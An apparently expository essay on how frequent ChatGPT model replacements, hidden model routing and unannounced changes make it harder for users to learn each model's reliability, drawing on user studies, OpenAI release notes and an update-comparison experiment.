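Users may still have noticed a real difference. They may have meant warmth or rhythm when they wrote "empathy", and OpenAI acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". GPT-5-mini was also a reduced version of GPT-5, and Keeman and Keeman tested the models outside ChatGPT with their own short system prompt.

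### Why do protest posts not represent all users?

Users who preferred GPT-5, or saw no difference, had little reason to post under a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o. People who moved to another model without trouble probably stopped posting, which may partly explain why only 2.3% of Wu's usable posts were mainly about alternatives.

The percentages are also shares of posts rather than of users, so a few very active users can have a large effect on the results. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, which averaged about four. People also write for an audience, and Lai notes that they may exaggerate their grief or anger. The studies can help identify the kinds of loss people experienced, but not the share of ChatGPT's users who experienced them.

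OpenAI's own figure, by contrast, probably understates how many people the change affected. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then GPT-4o was no longer the default, and if the figure covers everyone, it includes free users, who could not choose it. The figure also leaves out people who had reluctantly moved to a newer model because they expected GPT-4o to disappear. To find out how many people's expectations an update disrupts, researchers would need to ask a random sample of users, before and after it, to predict what the model will get right.

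### What happens when the model changes during a conversation?

Even while GPT-4o was available, choosing it did not guarantee that it would write every answer. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, to give more careful answers to people who might be in distress. Later that month, after complaints about GPT-4o's responses, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing this. He said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that the system decides message by message, switches only temporarily and names the active model if the user asks.

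Switching between models can improve answers but make it harder for users to learn how reliable each model is. Suppose the model a user has chosen is right 95% of the time. The system sends one message in five to a second model, which is right on 80% of the messages it receives. Out of 100 answers, each model gets four wrong. If the user doesn't know about the second model, she will blame her chosen model for all eight mistakes and conclude that it is right 92% of the time. If the system starts sending two messages in five to the second model, overall accuracy falls to 89%. She will think her model has got worse, although neither model has changed.

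The rule for choosing which model answers may depend on things she can't see, and it may change. In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began sending these sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. A fixed rule would be less of a problem. If the second model always handled medical questions, for example, she could learn to be more careful with medical answers without knowing why.

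ChatGPT users can also get a different model for reasons unrelated to what they ask. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it retired GPT-5.1 that month, old conversations continued on newer models.

A model can start to behave differently without a change of name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened it for a third, called Extended. It corrected this 25 days later. Users who suspected in January that Extended had got worse may have been right, but they could not have told the change apart from a run of hard questions.

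Researchers have the same difficulty. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because, he writes, OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without publishing the changes. Over a longer period, he could not have told whether people's opinions had changed or the model had.

None of these studies tested how people learn about a chatbot that switches models. The closest evidence is Mohanty and colleagues' first experiment, in which every search went to one of two models at random. Participants could not tell when the model changed, even though the researchers asked them after almost every search. Since people also carry beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next, one model's mistakes could easily lower their trust in the other.

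Naming the active model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch. A label on every answer would let users link each mistake to the model that made it. The diary study suggests that with labels alone, users would still have to guess what each model does well.

### Do notices and side-by-side comparisons help?

Users learn from a notice that their expectations may be out of date, but not which ones. OpenAI's notes mostly describe what has improved. The July 2026 entry for GPT-5.6 Sol presents it as the company's flagship model for complex work in coding, research and science. The entry mentions no task on which the model is less reliable than its predecessor, although Xu and Wu found that it did worse on their tests of mathematics and following instructions. A physicist who had relied on GPT-5.5 for calculations would find no reason in the entry to recheck the new model's.

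Solomon and colleagues' experiment with the ball-collecting agent offers better evidence about what to show people. After each update, one group of the 280 participants was told only that the agent had changed. The others could reject the update after comparing the two versions on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had just corrected. This happened even though Solomon and colleagues had warned everyone that updates could do harm. An update can fix the problem a person complained about but cause others elsewhere, and a demonstration of the fix will not reveal them.

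People did not seem to realise this. Those who saw the board they had corrected rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, compared with 4.55 among those who saw the board with the largest difference). A developer who chose demonstrations by asking users which they found most helpful could pick the wrong kind.

People's final agents scored 9.77 on average in the largest-difference group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. This gap doesn't show how much worse a notice is at informing people, because the notice-only group had to accept every update. A fairer test would have let both groups choose whether to accept each update.

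Chatbot users could make a similar comparison by giving both versions a set of their own past tasks. If the new version is reliably worse at 5% of a user's tasks, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Users would do better to start with the tasks where they no longer check the answers, since a new error there would do the most harm.

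### Can users keep the old version?

To compare two versions, a user needs access to both. An overlap period gives her that access and lets her finish current work with the model she knows. Naito recommends short overlaps and public logs of changes but did not test either. The diary study offers some indirect support for overlaps, since its users chose to combine the two models for 19 of the 100 photographs. Nobody has yet compared users who had an overlap period with users who did not.

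The notice OpenAI gives before removing a model has varied by customer and by model. It gave individual users about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom assistants until 3 April 2026, about nine weeks after the announcement. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations turn on selected older models for a limited time. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

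A longer overlap helps only if people use it to learn about the replacement. Someone who uses only the old model for all 90 days will be no better prepared for the switch than if the overlap had been shorter.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can often choose a dated snapshot, which should stay the same while the main model changes. Their knowledge of the model's errors then stays relevant, but the errors also remain. For example, an organisation that kept using GPT-4o for emotional support would have kept a model that was weak at recognising a crisis.

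Snapshots don't cover every version. Wu reports that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. The most recent GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, and in February 2026 the company withdrew the version that had tracked the model in ChatGPT. Snapshots also expire. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, among the models due to be shut off, and notes that customers would also lose the versions they had trained on their own data.

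### How often do users have to start again?

By late 2026, the leading companies were replacing models often enough for outside websites to publish calendars of the changes. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) covers 12 days and includes a deadline for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shutdown of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and a price change for Google's Gemini 4.

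OpenAI introduced or updated its main GPT-6 models five times between 22 September and 26 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The model a person gets also depends on their plan and on which part of ChatGPT they open. In October, ordinary chats used GPT-6 Sol for people on the Plus, Pro and business plans, and GPT-6 Luna for those on the Free and Go plans. The tabs for longer work and coding had their own selection of models, and one update there changed the model behind a default setting for some subscribers. Something a person learns about ChatGPT in one tab may therefore be wrong in another. However, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in its desktop coding app, it kept the models that users had selected manually.

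Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* on 24 November that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. As with GPT-4o, complaints from fans don't show how most users felt. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached ChatGPT only 138 days earlier. A subscriber who asked it two questions a day would have received 276 answers in that time. If 3% were wrong and she noticed every mistake, she would have had about eight to learn from.
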